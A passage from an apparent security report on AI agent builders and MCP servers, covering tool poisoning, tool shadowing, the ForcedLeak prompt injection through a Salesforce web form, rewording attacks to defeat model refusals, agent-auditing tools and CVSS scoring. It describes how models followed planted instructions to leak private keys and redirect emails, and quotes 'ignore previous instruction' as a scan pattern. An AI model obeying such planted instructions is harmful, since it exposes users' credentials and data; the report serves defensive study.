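A model also reads the descriptions of its tools, and when a tool comes from an outside MCP server, the server's operator writes its description. If the operator of the delivery company's server acted maliciously, or an attacker took over the server, the tool descriptions could contain instructions for the support bot's model.

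Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested attacks through third-party tools on four desktop applications: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. In one attack, which researchers call tool poisoning, they wrote instructions into the description of a simple calculator tool, directing the model to read a private key file first and pass the contents along in a spare field. The model used the application's own file reader to fetch the key, then sent it to the calculator's operator.

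In the second attack, tool shadowing, a malicious tool's description included a claim that emails should go to a different address. The model then changed the recipient when it called a legitimate email tool from another server. The malicious tool never ran, so a log of its calls would be empty. In the shop's case, the parcel-tracking tool could redirect the bot's order emails this way even if no customer ever asked about a parcel.

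Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted instructions in most tests, while GPT-4o ignored them more often. Gemini sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but still followed them. False error messages about a missing required value worked more often than false tool descriptions. The researchers ran each test only five times, which is enough to show that the attacks are possible but not to estimate their success rates reliably.

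They did not test any low-code platforms. These platforms also pass tool descriptions to the model, so the redirected email attack should work there too if the model chooses the recipient. Stealing a key file would be harder, because the support bot can't read files unless the flow author adds a tool for it. However, the desktop applications ask the user to confirm each call by default, whereas such approval was rare in the n8n flows that Tang and colleagues studied.

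### How a hostile server gets listed

People often find MCP servers through registries, public catalogues that anyone can submit to. OX Security submitted a harmless test server to 11 registries, and 9 listed it, so their checks were evidently too weak to stop it. The test didn't measure how many hostile servers the registries contain or whether flow authors install tools from them. A shop can avoid the registries by copying the parcel-tracking server's address from the delivery company's own documentation.

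An attacker can also take over a server that is already listed. Most registries in Li and Gao's study only link to code on GitHub, and the links go out of date. They found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, leaving the names free for anyone to register. Another 304 listings used the old names of accounts that had since been renamed, and those old names were also free. Anyone who registered one of these names could publish a different program behind a familiar listing.

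Some owners had exposed their own GitHub access tokens. The researchers found nine in 5,659 setup examples on the registry mcp.so, and five still worked in July 2025. An attacker with a working token could have altered the owner's public code, including the tool descriptions.

Checking a server once is not enough if it can change later. Users often start MCP servers with npx and a tag that always fetches the latest version, so a flow author who reviews the parcel tracker on Monday may be running different code on Tuesday. Package names can also be confusingly similar. On npm, researchers found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and in about four fifths of the groups the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers probably meant no harm, but a hostile package would be hard to tell from the others.

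### Flaws in honest servers

A server can also be dangerous because its developer made a mistake. Three teams looked for such mistakes: Li and Gao; Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *VIPER-MCP*; and Huang, Tang and colleagues (October 2026) in *My Credentials, Please*. Their totals are not comparable because they counted different things.

| Study | Collected | Main finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
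| Li and Gao | 67,057 servers from six registries | 833 servers with exploitable flaws, 18 with suspicious descriptions | Automated scan of the code, with a sample checked by hand |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | 106 previously unknown flaws | A complete attack through an agent for each flaw |
| Huang and colleagues | 21,097 listings from nine registries | 150 confirmed cases of access to files out of bounds | Test calls, most of which returned a planted secret |

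Li and Gao flagged 833 servers as flawed, roughly 2.7% of the about 31,000 from which their program could extract tools, though a server listed in several registries may count more than once. Dividing 833 by 67,057 would understate the rate, because they scanned code in only four of the six registries. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37, so most of the 833 probably have real flaws.

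The 18 suspicious descriptions are weaker evidence of an actual threat because most belonged to demonstrations, including a server built to teach people about such attacks. Hostile descriptions therefore seem to have been rare in mid-2025. But the scan searched for telltale wording, such as variations on "ignore previous instruction", and would miss an attacker's plausible sentence about where emails should go.

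VIPER-MCP reports fewer flaws because it requires more proof. It traces a tool's input through the code to a dangerous operation, then has an agent process an ordinary-looking request, and counts the flaw only if the attack has a visible effect. Sixty-seven of the 106 flaws have received CVE identifiers so far. One confirmed flaw was in bytebot, a popular program that lets an agent operate a computer. Its tool for writing files inserted the file's path into a system command that ran with root rights, so an attacker could add another command by including it in the path.

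The model sometimes hindered attacks. In a test on a server called context-sync, the agent repeatedly rewrote the strange-looking input as harmless text before passing it on. VIPER-MCP got the input through unchanged by the seventh round, and the attack had a visible effect in the eighth. A server's developer can't rely on this rewriting for protection, because the model has no information about the flaw and only changes values that look wrong.

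The 106 flaws are a minimum, because Sun and colleagues searched for only three types: injected commands, web requests to addresses the attacker chooses, and access to files outside the intended folder. They excluded SQL injection, code injection, and tools meant to run commands, like the one in the n8n Telegram template. In a separate trial, VIPER-MCP detected 120 of 130 servers known to be vulnerable, but it had itself discovered 67 of the 130. If it found all 67 again, it detected 53 of the other 63.

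Huang and colleagues studied tools that access files they have no legitimate reason to read. Of the 4,806 servers they could classify, 787 (16.4%) could use files although file handling was not their stated purpose. Many programs save data to disk for good reasons, and the researchers treat this number only as a first filter.

The 150 confirmed cases come from a better test. The researchers placed a fake credential outside the area each tool should need, then made a call that tried to read it. They counted a case as confirmed only if the attack succeeded without a sandbox and failed inside one, while a normal call still worked in the sandbox. In 136 cases the tool returned the exact fake credential. The researchers made the harmful calls themselves, so the test doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get a model to make them. They also used a language model to help estimate the area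 each tool should need, and did not measure how accurate those estimates were.

Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, had a flaw (CVE-2026-27735) that let its tool for adding files to the next saved version accept paths outside the project. A second tool, which displays pending changes, would then show the contents of a file such as a private key. Each call looked like routine project work. Version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw by refusing such paths.

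None of the three studies examined an agent builder or counted how many flows use a flawed server. Their numbers describe the servers that flow authors can choose from. Who is harmed by a flaw depends on where the server runs. If Flowise starts it through stdio, the transport used by the servers that Huang and colleagues tested, the flaw may expose the files of everyone who uses the installation. If the delivery company runs it elsewhere, the flaw mostly endangers the company's machine and any data and tokens the shop sends there.

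### When the vendor runs the server

Some companies avoid running a server by using a builder that the vendor hosts, such as Salesforce's Agentforce or Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The vendor installs the updates and isolates the code, but the agent still needs access to the customer's data and still reads text from strangers.

In September 2025, Noma Security published an attack on Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. The attack used Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a contact form on a company's website and saves each entry as a sales lead. The researchers wrote instructions for the agent in the form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked Agentforce to deal with the new lead, the agent read the description, followed the instructions in it as well as the employee's request, and looked up other leads' contact details.

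To get the data out, the instructions made the agent include an image in its answer, with the stolen details in the image's web address. Displaying the answer would send a request for the image, including those details, to the image's server. Salesforce allowed such requests only to domains on an approved list, but the registration of one listed domain had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

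Salesforce took the domain back and, from 8 September 2025, restricted its agents to sending output to trusted addresses. Customers could not have made this fix themselves, because Salesforce controlled the list of trusted addresses, but they didn't have to install anything. ForcedLeak used access that the customer had given the agent, without running code on any server or stealing a password. Customers could therefore protect themselves by limiting which records an agent could read while it processed text from a public form.

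## How these design oversights arise and how auditors find them

Separate teams built Flowise, Langflow and n8n, but their products have similar flaws. The documented cases suggest six explanations. Some have direct evidence, such as a maintainer's statement or the code, and others are inferences from the flaws themselves.

| Proposed cause | Supporting case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers move a tool designed for one user's computer to a shared server | Flowise's use of the stdio transport | Direct for stdio's origin, inferred for Flowise's reasons |
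| Developers make a parser lenient for convenience | Flowise's `Function()` line | Direct for the leniency, inferred for the choice of method |
| Developers assume that endpoints serving only the editor are harmless | Langflow's code validator and Flowise's "Available Actions" menu | Inferred |
| The server trusts requests from the platform's own front end | Flowise's internal-request header | Direct, from the server's code |
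| Repairs block known inputs and leave the path open | Flowise's successive checks on stdio settings | Direct, from code changes and a statement |
| Maintainers avoid breaking features that users rely on | Flowise's decision to leave stdio on by default | Direct, from a statement |

### How strong the evidence is

The last two causes have the best evidence, and in Flowise both come from the same decision. Its developers left stdio on to preserve features that users might rely on, and checked the settings instead. Obsidian Security concedes that isolating the programs would usually have taken more work to release without breaking users' flows. n8n also closed gaps in its expression sandbox one at a time, but its motive is unknown.

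For the first cause, Obsidian Security suggests that Flowise wanted the convenience of reusing existing local tools, which is plausible but is not Flowise's own account. Langflow provides more direct evidence, because a warning about automatic login in its source code shows that the developers knew the difference between a personal computer and a shared server. Leaving automatic login on by default was therefore more a choice than an oversight.

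Flowise's developers clearly wanted a lenient parser, since their fix kept the leniency, but nobody has explained why they first implemented it by executing the text as code.

The third cause has the weakest evidence. Langflow's validator had no login check, which fits the idea that its developers saw it as a harmless aid for the editor. But outsiders had flagged the same address long before Langflow put it behind a login in March 2025. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists it as CVE-2023-40977. The researchers reported all their findings to the developers concerned and presented the expanded paper in October 2024. A mistaken assumption could explain the original design but hardly the delay. Langflow let logged-in users run code anyway, so its developers may have thought the report described an intended feature.

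A seventh cause, specific to agents, is that developers rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found 34 exploitable flaws in 20 open-source agents with web interfaces. To exploit 14 of them, the researchers had to get around the model's refusals or the instructions in its prompt, while only five required escaping a sandbox. There is direct evidence of this reliance in TaskWeaver, a Microsoft project, whose developers had written a sentence into the product's own prompt telling the model to reject risky requests.

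### Which causes are new

Most of these causes are familiar from older web software. Flowise executed JSON text years after the JSON standard warned against it, and web developers have long known that anyone can forge a header. Other old problems include incomplete lists of forbidden inputs, unprotected helper pages, and reluctance to break a feature that customers use.

Two causes take a new form in agent builders. The first is that stdio connectors are designed to let users choose a program for the server to start, which ordinary web applications rarely allow. The second is the model, which *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes as a possible new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. Text now reaches the same dangerous functions through a component that can rewrite it or send it somewhere else.

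According to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), weakness catalogues such as CWE were designed for conventional software with predictable behaviour and cover weaknesses specific to models and agents only to a limited extent. CWE now has an entry, CWE-1426, for software that fails to check a model's output properly. The settings and login flaws in Flowise and Langflow fit the older entries well enough.

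### Tracing a message to a dangerous call

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in a popular agent, since patched, that shows how auditors trace data from source to sink. In simplified form, the faulty code looks like this:

```python
tools = {"web_search": WebSearch(),
         "checked_search": CheckedSearch()}

def chat(message):                            # source
    answer = ask_model(message)
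    tool = tools[answer["tool"]]
    return tool.run(answer["content"])

class CheckedSearch:
    def run(self, content):
        if "source_doc" in content:
            return eval(content.split(":")[1])    # sink
```

The second tool searches documents after checking the user's permissions. It expects a label, a colon and a value, and it passes the value to `eval()`, which executes it. An attacker asks the agent for a permission-checked search and puts Python code after the colon. The model picks the tool whose name fits the request and copies the attacker's text into the tool's `content` input. The code would not run if the tool treated the value as plain text.

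An auditor usually works backward from the sink, in this case a call to `eval()`. They find the function that contains the call, then every line that calls that function, and continue until they reach code that receives outside input. The auditor then checks whether an attacker's text can reach `eval()` from there and whether anything on the path would stop it.

An ordinary code scanner has trouble with the second step, because no line calls `CheckedSearch.run` by its full name. The line in `chat` calls `run` on whichever tool the model's answer selects, and that answer doesn't exist until someone sends a message. A scanner that ignores the link misses the flaw, while one that connects the line to every function called `run` reports many paths that can never occur.

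Agent builders contain many links that are resolved at runtime. A request from Flowise's canvas names a connector and an operation, and the server looks up both when the request arrives. With a stdio setting, some of the code isn't in the platform's repository, because npx downloads it when the connector starts.

### When the model decides the order

The model also decides how many tools to use and in what order. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a patch to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step fits the request, but together they run a stranger's code on the machine. A scanner that examines the four tools separately may find nothing wrong with the first three and does not connect them to the fourth. The data may also pass through a saved file or a database record, so no line of code passes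 it directly from one tool to the next.

ChainFuzzer works out which tools could pass data to a dangerous one, then writes requests meant to make the agent use them in that order. In 20 open-source agents with 998 tools, it confirmed 365 flaws, 302 of which needed more than one tool. Because ChainFuzzer looks for such chains, that share probably overstates how common multi-tool flaws are among all flaws in agents.

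The experiment also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. At first, the agents followed the intended chain in only 27% of cases, but this rose to 95% after the program revised its requests using records of what the agents did. Models also refused or weakened many attack texts. Rewording the plain versions raised their success rate from 18% to 89%, although the faulty code was the same.

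Testers of ordinary software often measure progress by how many code branches their inputs have reached. *VeriGrey* (2026) argues that this measure works much less well for agents, because the branches that run don't represent what the agent does. The support bot, for example, could run the same lines whether it emails the right customer or the wrong one.

### From LLMSmith to later tools

LLMSmith, a program by Liu, Deng and colleagues, was an early attempt to automate this kind of audit. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that the 2023 version found 13 flaws in six frameworks. The expanded version found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks. LLMSmith searched backward from dangerous functions, finding their callers by matching function names as text. It did not track data, so people had to check each call path by hand. Of the 51 paths it extracted, 44 allowed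 an attacker to run code.

LLMSmith did much worse on the 20 agents that Liu, Zhang and colleagues later tested. It reported 342 paths, of which only 10 were real flaws, and missed 25 other flaws. It missed nine of these because calls were resolved at run time, and the other 16 because it looked for only three dangerous functions.

Later tools have improved on it in two main ways. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's output as the untrusted source and tracks it to 236 dangerous functions, so it doesn't have to follow the data through the model. It then uses a language model to discard paths that an outsider can't influence or that a check makes safe. AgentFuzz (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) runs the agent and counts a flaw only when its test text reaches the dangerous function. None of its 34 reports was a false alarm. VIPER-MCP also requires a visible effect before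 it counts a flaw.

These tools are hard to rank, because each new one did best on the test set its own researchers assembled.

| Test set | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 flaws in the 20 agents tested with AgentFuzz | 10 | 34 | Not tested |
| 35 known flaws collected to test TaintP2X | 17 | 7 | 27 |

AgentFuzz found only seven flaws in the second set partly because it could not set up and run many of the programs automatically. TaintP2X analyzes code without running it, so it avoids this problem and can cover far more projects. It reported 101 suspicious paths in 4,772 repositories, but developers have confirmed only seven as flaws. The true number is probably higher, since the lack of a reply from a developer doesn't mean a report is wrong.

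The first row also overstates AgentFuzz's performance, because the 35 flaws exclude any that every method missed. The researchers reviewed 83 of the places in the code that AgentFuzz had classified as safe and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored the attacker's text and used it only after a second message. At that rate, about ten flaws would remain among all such places, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

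A shared test set would make comparisons fairer. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 flaws in software built around language models, but uses them to test automatic repair rather than detection.

### Agent Audit and AgentLens

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, March 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's files without running them. It traces data in Python code and examines MCP settings files. It looks for passwords left in the text, servers from unverified sources and overly broad access to files. A scan of about 22,000 lines takes less than a second, so developers can run one after every change.

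*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a program that audits agents by trying to carry out attacks on them, which is why it takes about 40 minutes per agent. The researchers first map the agent's components and the calls and data that connect them. They mark weak points on the map, using public advisories and a model that reads the code, and add the agent's own safeguards. The program then looks for paths from an outside input to a dangerous operation, and a model writes a conversation of up to five turns to test each path. People review the results.

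| | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 22 samples of code and settings | Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code, all coding agents |
| Comparison tools | Semgrep and Bandit, two general code scanners | AgentFuzz and Agent Audit, on Langflow and Aider |
| Known flaws detected | 40 of 42 | 15 of 20, in a separate test on the agent OpenClaw |
| False alarms in that test | 6 | 0 |
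| New flaws confirmed | None reported | 44, of which 12 have CVE identifiers |

Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in its test. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, both without false alarms. (The paper reports a detection rate of 29.7% for Bandit, but that excludes five of the flaws, and the rate for all 42 is 26%.) The choice of samples explains much of the gap. Ten of the flaws are in MCP settings, for which Semgrep had no rules, and 12 are exposed credentials, of which Semgrep found one. If those groups don't overlap, Semgrep found nine of the other 20. The result is therefore stronger evidence for adding rules for MCP settings than for the claim that general scanners fail on agent code.

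Agent Audit also traces data only within a single function, so it can't follow a setting through the several layers of code between a web request and a connector. When Lv and colleagues ran it on Langflow, all of its findings were false positives. For example, it reported dummy keys in test files as exposed passwords. AgentFuzz found three real flaws in Langflow, and AgentLens found 11.

AgentLens found eight flaws in Aider, Agent Audit found three, and AgentFuzz found none. AgentFuzz had identified many possible paths, but none of its 30 test messages reached a dangerous function. AgentLens's map helps connect gaps that look minor separately. For example, Aider asks the user before it fetches a web page, but neither the code that asks nor the code that fetches checks where the address leads. A project's README file could therefore present an internal address of the company's cloud service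 as a link to documentation, and Aider would contact it if the user agreed.

The 44 new flaws are the strongest result of the two papers, because the researchers triggered every one of them. Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents contain, so the number doesn't show how many AgentLens missed. The OpenClaw test suggests that it misses about a quarter, but that estimate covers only the kinds of flaw that people had already found and published. The model behind AgentLens may have seen those flaws in its training data, but the same model on its own found at most two of the 20 in three attempts, so memorization can't explain much of the result.

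The label "code injection" also covers more in these records than in Flowise. Six of the 12 published flaws have this label, but in several of those six, an attacker hides instructions in a README file or a code comment and the model follows them. In one MetaGPT case, a malicious coding standard makes the agent write unsafe database queries. An auditor who searches for this label will find both injected program code and prompt injection.

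### How far the samples represent agent builders

Langflow is the only agent builder tested with all three of LLMSmith, AgentFuzz and AgentLens. It is not very representative of agent builders because it was designed to let users run Python without a sandbox. The 20 agents tested with AgentFuzz also included Dify and Bisheng, two other platforms with visual editors. AgentFuzz found seven flaws in Bisheng and none in Dify, so results can vary widely even among these platforms.

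Neither Flowise nor n8n was among the projects tested with AgentFuzz or AgentLens. Programming language is probably part of the reason, since several of these tools were built for Python, while Flowise and n8n run on Node.js. Agent Audit applies only simple pattern matching to JavaScript and TypeScript, so it could probably flag an obviously dangerous call but would not trace a setting to that call.

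What a test finds also depends on where it starts. AgentFuzz starts from the chat, as a customer would. A test of this kind would have missed the settings flaws in Flowise and the validator flaw in Langflow, because neither needed a chat message. LLMSmith was cruder but started from any function a user could call, so it found the validator flaw, along with a second flaw that let a loaded file run code. An imported flow later caused a similar problem in Flowise.

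Some flaws don't fit source-to-sink tracing. Flowise's internal header gave ordinary users administrator rights without their input reaching a dangerous function. In n8n, expressions are supposed to reach the code that evaluates them, and the flaw was a missing rule in the sandbox. To find the first kind of flaw, an auditor has to compare each account's intended permissions with what the server allows. To find the second, the auditor has to attack the sandbox directly.

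AgentLens may suit agent builders better than the other tools because it accepts uploaded files and API requests as starting points and accounts for permission checks. It found 11 flaws in Langflow, which is encouraging, but none of the 12 published CVE identifiers is for Langflow, so administrators can't use that list to tell whether their version is affected.

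## How severity is rated

Most of the flaws in Flowise, Langflow and n8n have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports teams responding to computer security incidents. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into the score. Analysts who answer differently get different scores for the same flaw, as happened with the Flowise function that executed connector settings as code.

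### Who assigns the score

The organisation that maintains a product, or a third party acting on its behalf, usually produces the score. Others may add their own. GCVE's record for CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in Langflow's code validator, contains two scores of 9.8, one from VulnCheck, which issued the identifier, and one from NVD.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector too. The vector lists the analyst's answers in abbreviated form, so readers can check the arithmetic and see which answers they disagree with.

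The published number is normally the base score. It covers features of the flaw that stay the same over time and on every installation, and it assumes a reasonable worst case. Version 3.1 of CVSS, from June 2019, asks these questions:

| Metric | Question | Answers and their constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From how far away can someone attack? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
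| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What rights does the attacker need beforehand? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Does another person have to take part? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Does the attack reach resources that a different authority controls? | Unchanged or changed |
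| Confidentiality (C) | How much information can the attacker read? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | The same three |
| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker disrupt the service? | The same three |

Scope determines which formula is used and has no constant of its own. A changed scope also raises the constants for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.5. An authority here is anything that decides who may access what, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox.

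### The formula, worked by hand

FIRST's specification calculates exploitability and impact separately, then adds them. The impact depends on a sub-score (ISS) that combines the three kinds of damage:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
Impact, scope changed   = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Score, scope unchanged = Impact + Exploitability
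Score, scope changed   = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)
```

The score is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

The two reports on the Flowise function agree on seven of the eight answers and differ only on scope. Both answer "none" for privileges, but the text of Kim SooHyun's advisory casts doubt on that answer, so low privileges are worth calculating too. According to the other six answers, the attack works over a network, its complexity is low, nobody else has to take part, and all three kinds of damage are high. These six fix most of the calculation:

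```
ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148

Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
Impact, scope changed   = 7.52 × 0.8858 − 3.25 × 0.8948^15 = 6.048

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × PR × 0.85 = 4.573 × PR
```

Only privileges and scope remain, and they give four possible scores.

| Privileges | Scope | Exploitability | Final step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Changed | 4.573 × 0.85 = 3.887 | 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.887) = 10.73, capped at 10 | 10.0 |
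| None | Unchanged | 4.573 × 0.85 = 3.887 | 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760 | 9.8 |
| Low | Changed | 4.573 × 0.68 = 3.110 | 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.110) = 9.891 | 9.9 |
| Low | Unchanged | 4.573 × 0.62 = 2.835 | 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708 | 8.8 |

CVE-2025-59528, Kim's report, has the answers in the top row, according to GitHub's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025). JFrog's report, CVE-2025-55346, has those in the second row, as GitHub's *Flowise vulnerable to RCE via Dynamic function constructor injection* (2025) records. (Its vector uses version 3.0 of CVSS, which gives the same result here.)

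The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. FIRST's working group assigned real vulnerabilities to severity groups, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores matched those groups to within half a point. The difference between 9.8 and 10.0 therefore means little. The difference between 8.8 and 9.8 matters more in practice, because scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high and scores from 9.0 critical, and a company may well set its update deadlines by these labels.

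### Privileges and scope in Flowise

Kim's advisory lists the required privileges as "none", but it also describes an attacker who needs only an API token, and one is used in its demonstration. FIRST reserves "none" for attackers with no authorisation before the attack. An attacker with a token already has some authorisation, so "low" fits the advisory's description better.

GitHub lists JFrog's report only against older versions, which had no login by default, so "none" is the right rating for the privileges required. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) allows a separate score for each version of a product, but a publisher that gives only one score must give the highest. An advisory covering every version before 3.0.6 could therefore properly have used "none". Kim's advisory, however, lists only 3.0.5.

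Scope is harder to rate. In the guide's example of a changed scope, a web application lets users edit pages in its own folders, but a flaw also lets them reach unrelated operating system files. Flowise 3.0.5 is similar because it decides what a token holder may do, and the flaw lets that person read and change files outside its control. The guide's contrasting example is a PDF reader with no access controls of its own. If a malicious document damages other files on the same computer, the scope is unchanged because the reader was never a separate authority. An old Flowise installation without a login is closer to the PDF reader.

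By this reasoning, version 3.0.5 should get 9.9 and the older versions 9.8. The published score of 10.0 combines the missing login of the older versions with the access controls of the newer version.

There is also a case for a score of 8.8. Under the guide, scope does not change if users already have a valid path across the boundary. Flowise's connector was designed to start programs on the server, so someone who accepts that design as a valid path would leave the scope unchanged. However, a token for calling a bot should not include the right to read the server's files. The argument is also weaker because JFrog had reported the ability to launch programs as a vulnerability in itself, and version 3.0.5 had already added checks to restrict it.

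### A score that did not match its vector

The vector is worth reading because the recorded score can disagree with it, as it does for CVE-2026-40933, the flaw in Flowise's list of permitted programs. The official CVE record gives a score of 10, but its vector specifies low privileges and changed scope, with the worst possible value for every other metric. That vector produces a score of 9.9, as calculated in the table's third row. Under CVSS version 3.1, no flaw that requires even low privileges can reach 10.0.

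vuln.today's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) dates NVD's correction from 10.0 to 9.9 to 21 April 2026, the day the record appeared. OSV also gives 9.9. The official record still contained the 10 after its update the next day, so a tool that copies the stored number and a tool that calculates from the vector can disagree about the same flaw.

The 0.1-point difference does not affect the repair, but a reader who sees 10.0 could reasonably conclude that the attacker needs no account, when the attack in this record requires one.

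The vector also describes only one attack route. Obsidian Security's attack through an imported flow needs no account, but an employee must load the file. Because the attack requires no privileges, requires user interaction and changes scope, its exploitability is 2.835 and its score is 9.6. This is lower than 9.9, even though anyone who can persuade an employee to try a template can carry out the attack.

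Even the attack vector is debatable for such a file. FIRST's guide uses "local" when one program downloads a malicious file and another program with the flaw opens it, and "network" when the flawed program receives the data itself. An employee's browser downloads the flow, which supports "local" and a score of 8.6, but Flowise then receives it through its web interface, which supports "network". "Network" seems the better choice because the vulnerable server is a network service.

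### The n8n form: one flaw or two

The flaw in n8n's forms, CVE-2026-27493, let a customer's answer run as an expression. Its advisory, as reproduced by OSV, lists scores of 9.0 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.5 under CVSS 4.0. n8n rates the flaw high rather than critical.

The CVSS 3.1 vector specifies high attack complexity, no required privileges and changed scope. High complexity lowers the exploitability subscore to 2.221. Adding the impact subscore of 6.048 and multiplying by 1.08, the factor for changed scope, gives 8.93, which rounds up to 9.0. With low complexity, the score would have been 10.0.

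Version 4.0 adds a metric called attack requirements, for conditions that must exist on the target, and replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* also lists the distinction between passive and active user interaction among the new metrics. For the n8n flaw, complexity becomes low and the unusual form counts as an attack requirement. The score is half a point higher because the method changed, not because anyone found the flaw more dangerous.

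n8n bases its lower rating on the rarity of such forms, the difficulty of finding one and the need for another flaw. FIRST's rules for version 3.1 exclude the first two reasons. Analysts must assume that the target has the necessary configuration, unless it is an unreasonable one such as deliberately disabled security, and that the attacker has already found the flaw. A stray equals sign is an accident, so it should not reduce the score. On a strict reading, even the published answer of high complexity is doubtful if it rests on the form's configuration.

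n8n's best argument for its label is that an attacker needs another flaw to do more damage. FIRST tells analysts to count only the damage they are confident an attacker can achieve, and the form flaw alone exposes only the data available to expressions. If the damage is limited to reading data, with low attack complexity and unchanged scope, the score is 5.3 for a minor leak and 7.5 for a serious one. The higher score would match n8n's label.

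The published scores rate the form flaw and an escape from the expression sandbox together, as a chain. FIRST permits this if the analyst also lists each flaw in the chain with its own score. The combined score uses the easiest attack conditions and the worst damage in the chain.

The combined score for the form flaw and the sandbox flaw, CVE-2026-27577, is the more useful one for an administrator who runs an old version of n8n with a vulnerable form, because the same versions had both flaws. Comparing the form flaw with other single flaws requires a score for that flaw alone, which the advisory doesn't provide.

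### When the attack goes through a model

Prompt injection makes two of the questions difficult to answer. One is attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success takes measurable preparation or depends on conditions the attacker can't control. A model may refuse a malicious request and later follow a reworded version. The attacks that Fendley and colleagues tested took some preparation, but only a few rounds of revision.

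The user interaction metric depends on whether someone other than the attacker has to trigger the attack. A customer who sends the harmful message to the support bot needs nobody else, but an attacker who hides instructions in a table's column names has to wait for an employee to ask about the table. The metric counts only human users, so whether the model complies can affect only the complexity rating.

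These choices move the score a long way. Suppose the attacker has no account and gains full control of the server, with scope unchanged. Under version 3.1, the four combinations give:

| | Nobody else takes part | Another person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| High complexity | 8.1 | 7.5 |

Published scores disagree in this way. GitHub (2026) scored CVE-2026-41264, the flaw in Flowise's CSV agent, at 9.2 under version 4.0. It chose high complexity, present attack requirements and no user interaction. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, scores a similar hypothetical attack in its proposal for rating agents. In that attack, an attacker injects instructions through an agent's public interface, and the agent uses its tools to infect internal systems. OWASP chose low complexity and active user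 interaction, for a score of 9.4.

GitHub's rating for user interaction fits a public chat better than OWASP's, because the attacker sends the message and no victim has to do anything. OWASP explains several other ratings in its vector but not this one. Its complexity ratings also vary between examples, and it rates complexity "high" in another scenario, where a crafted message has to pass one agent and crash the next. That distinction is sensible because the message has to work on two systems, but CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 leave such judgments to analysts.

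A consistent practice would be to answer "low" once a tester has a text that works reliably against the product's usual model, and to record the model and the number of attempts. A later model might resist the same text, but the faulty code would still be there.

### Adjusting a score to one server

FIRST's guide states that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Severity describes how bad a successful attack would be and how hard it is to carry out. Likelihood is the chance that someone will attempt an attack. Urgency depends on severity, likelihood and what the server holds.

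CVSS has two optional groups of metrics that adjust the base score to fit a real situation. Temporal metrics cover the state of attack code, the availability of a fix and confidence in the report. Environmental metrics let an administrator replace the base values with ones that suit their own server.

Suppose the shop runs a Flowise version with the 9.8 flaw on a network unreachable from the internet. The guide allows the administrator to change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent". Exploitability then falls to 2.835 and the score to 8.8. If attack code is widely available and an official fix exists, the temporal part multiplies the score by 0.95, giving 8.4 after rounding.

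Both reductions can be misleading. A hostile web page or an imported flow can reach a server inside a private network through an employee's browser, as the attacks on Langflow and Flowise demonstrated. The score also drops as soon as a fix exists, even if the shop hasn't installed it. The lower score is useful for comparing this flaw with ones that nobody can repair yet, but it doesn't justify postponing the update.

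Administrators can also use the environmental metrics to raise a score. FIRST advises setting a high confidentiality requirement for any system that stores login credentials without encryption, including credentials written into scripts. A flow with an access token typed into its settings would often qualify. However, the higher requirement adds almost nothing to the scores of flaws that already have the maximum damage ratings.

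### Four signals on one Langflow flaw

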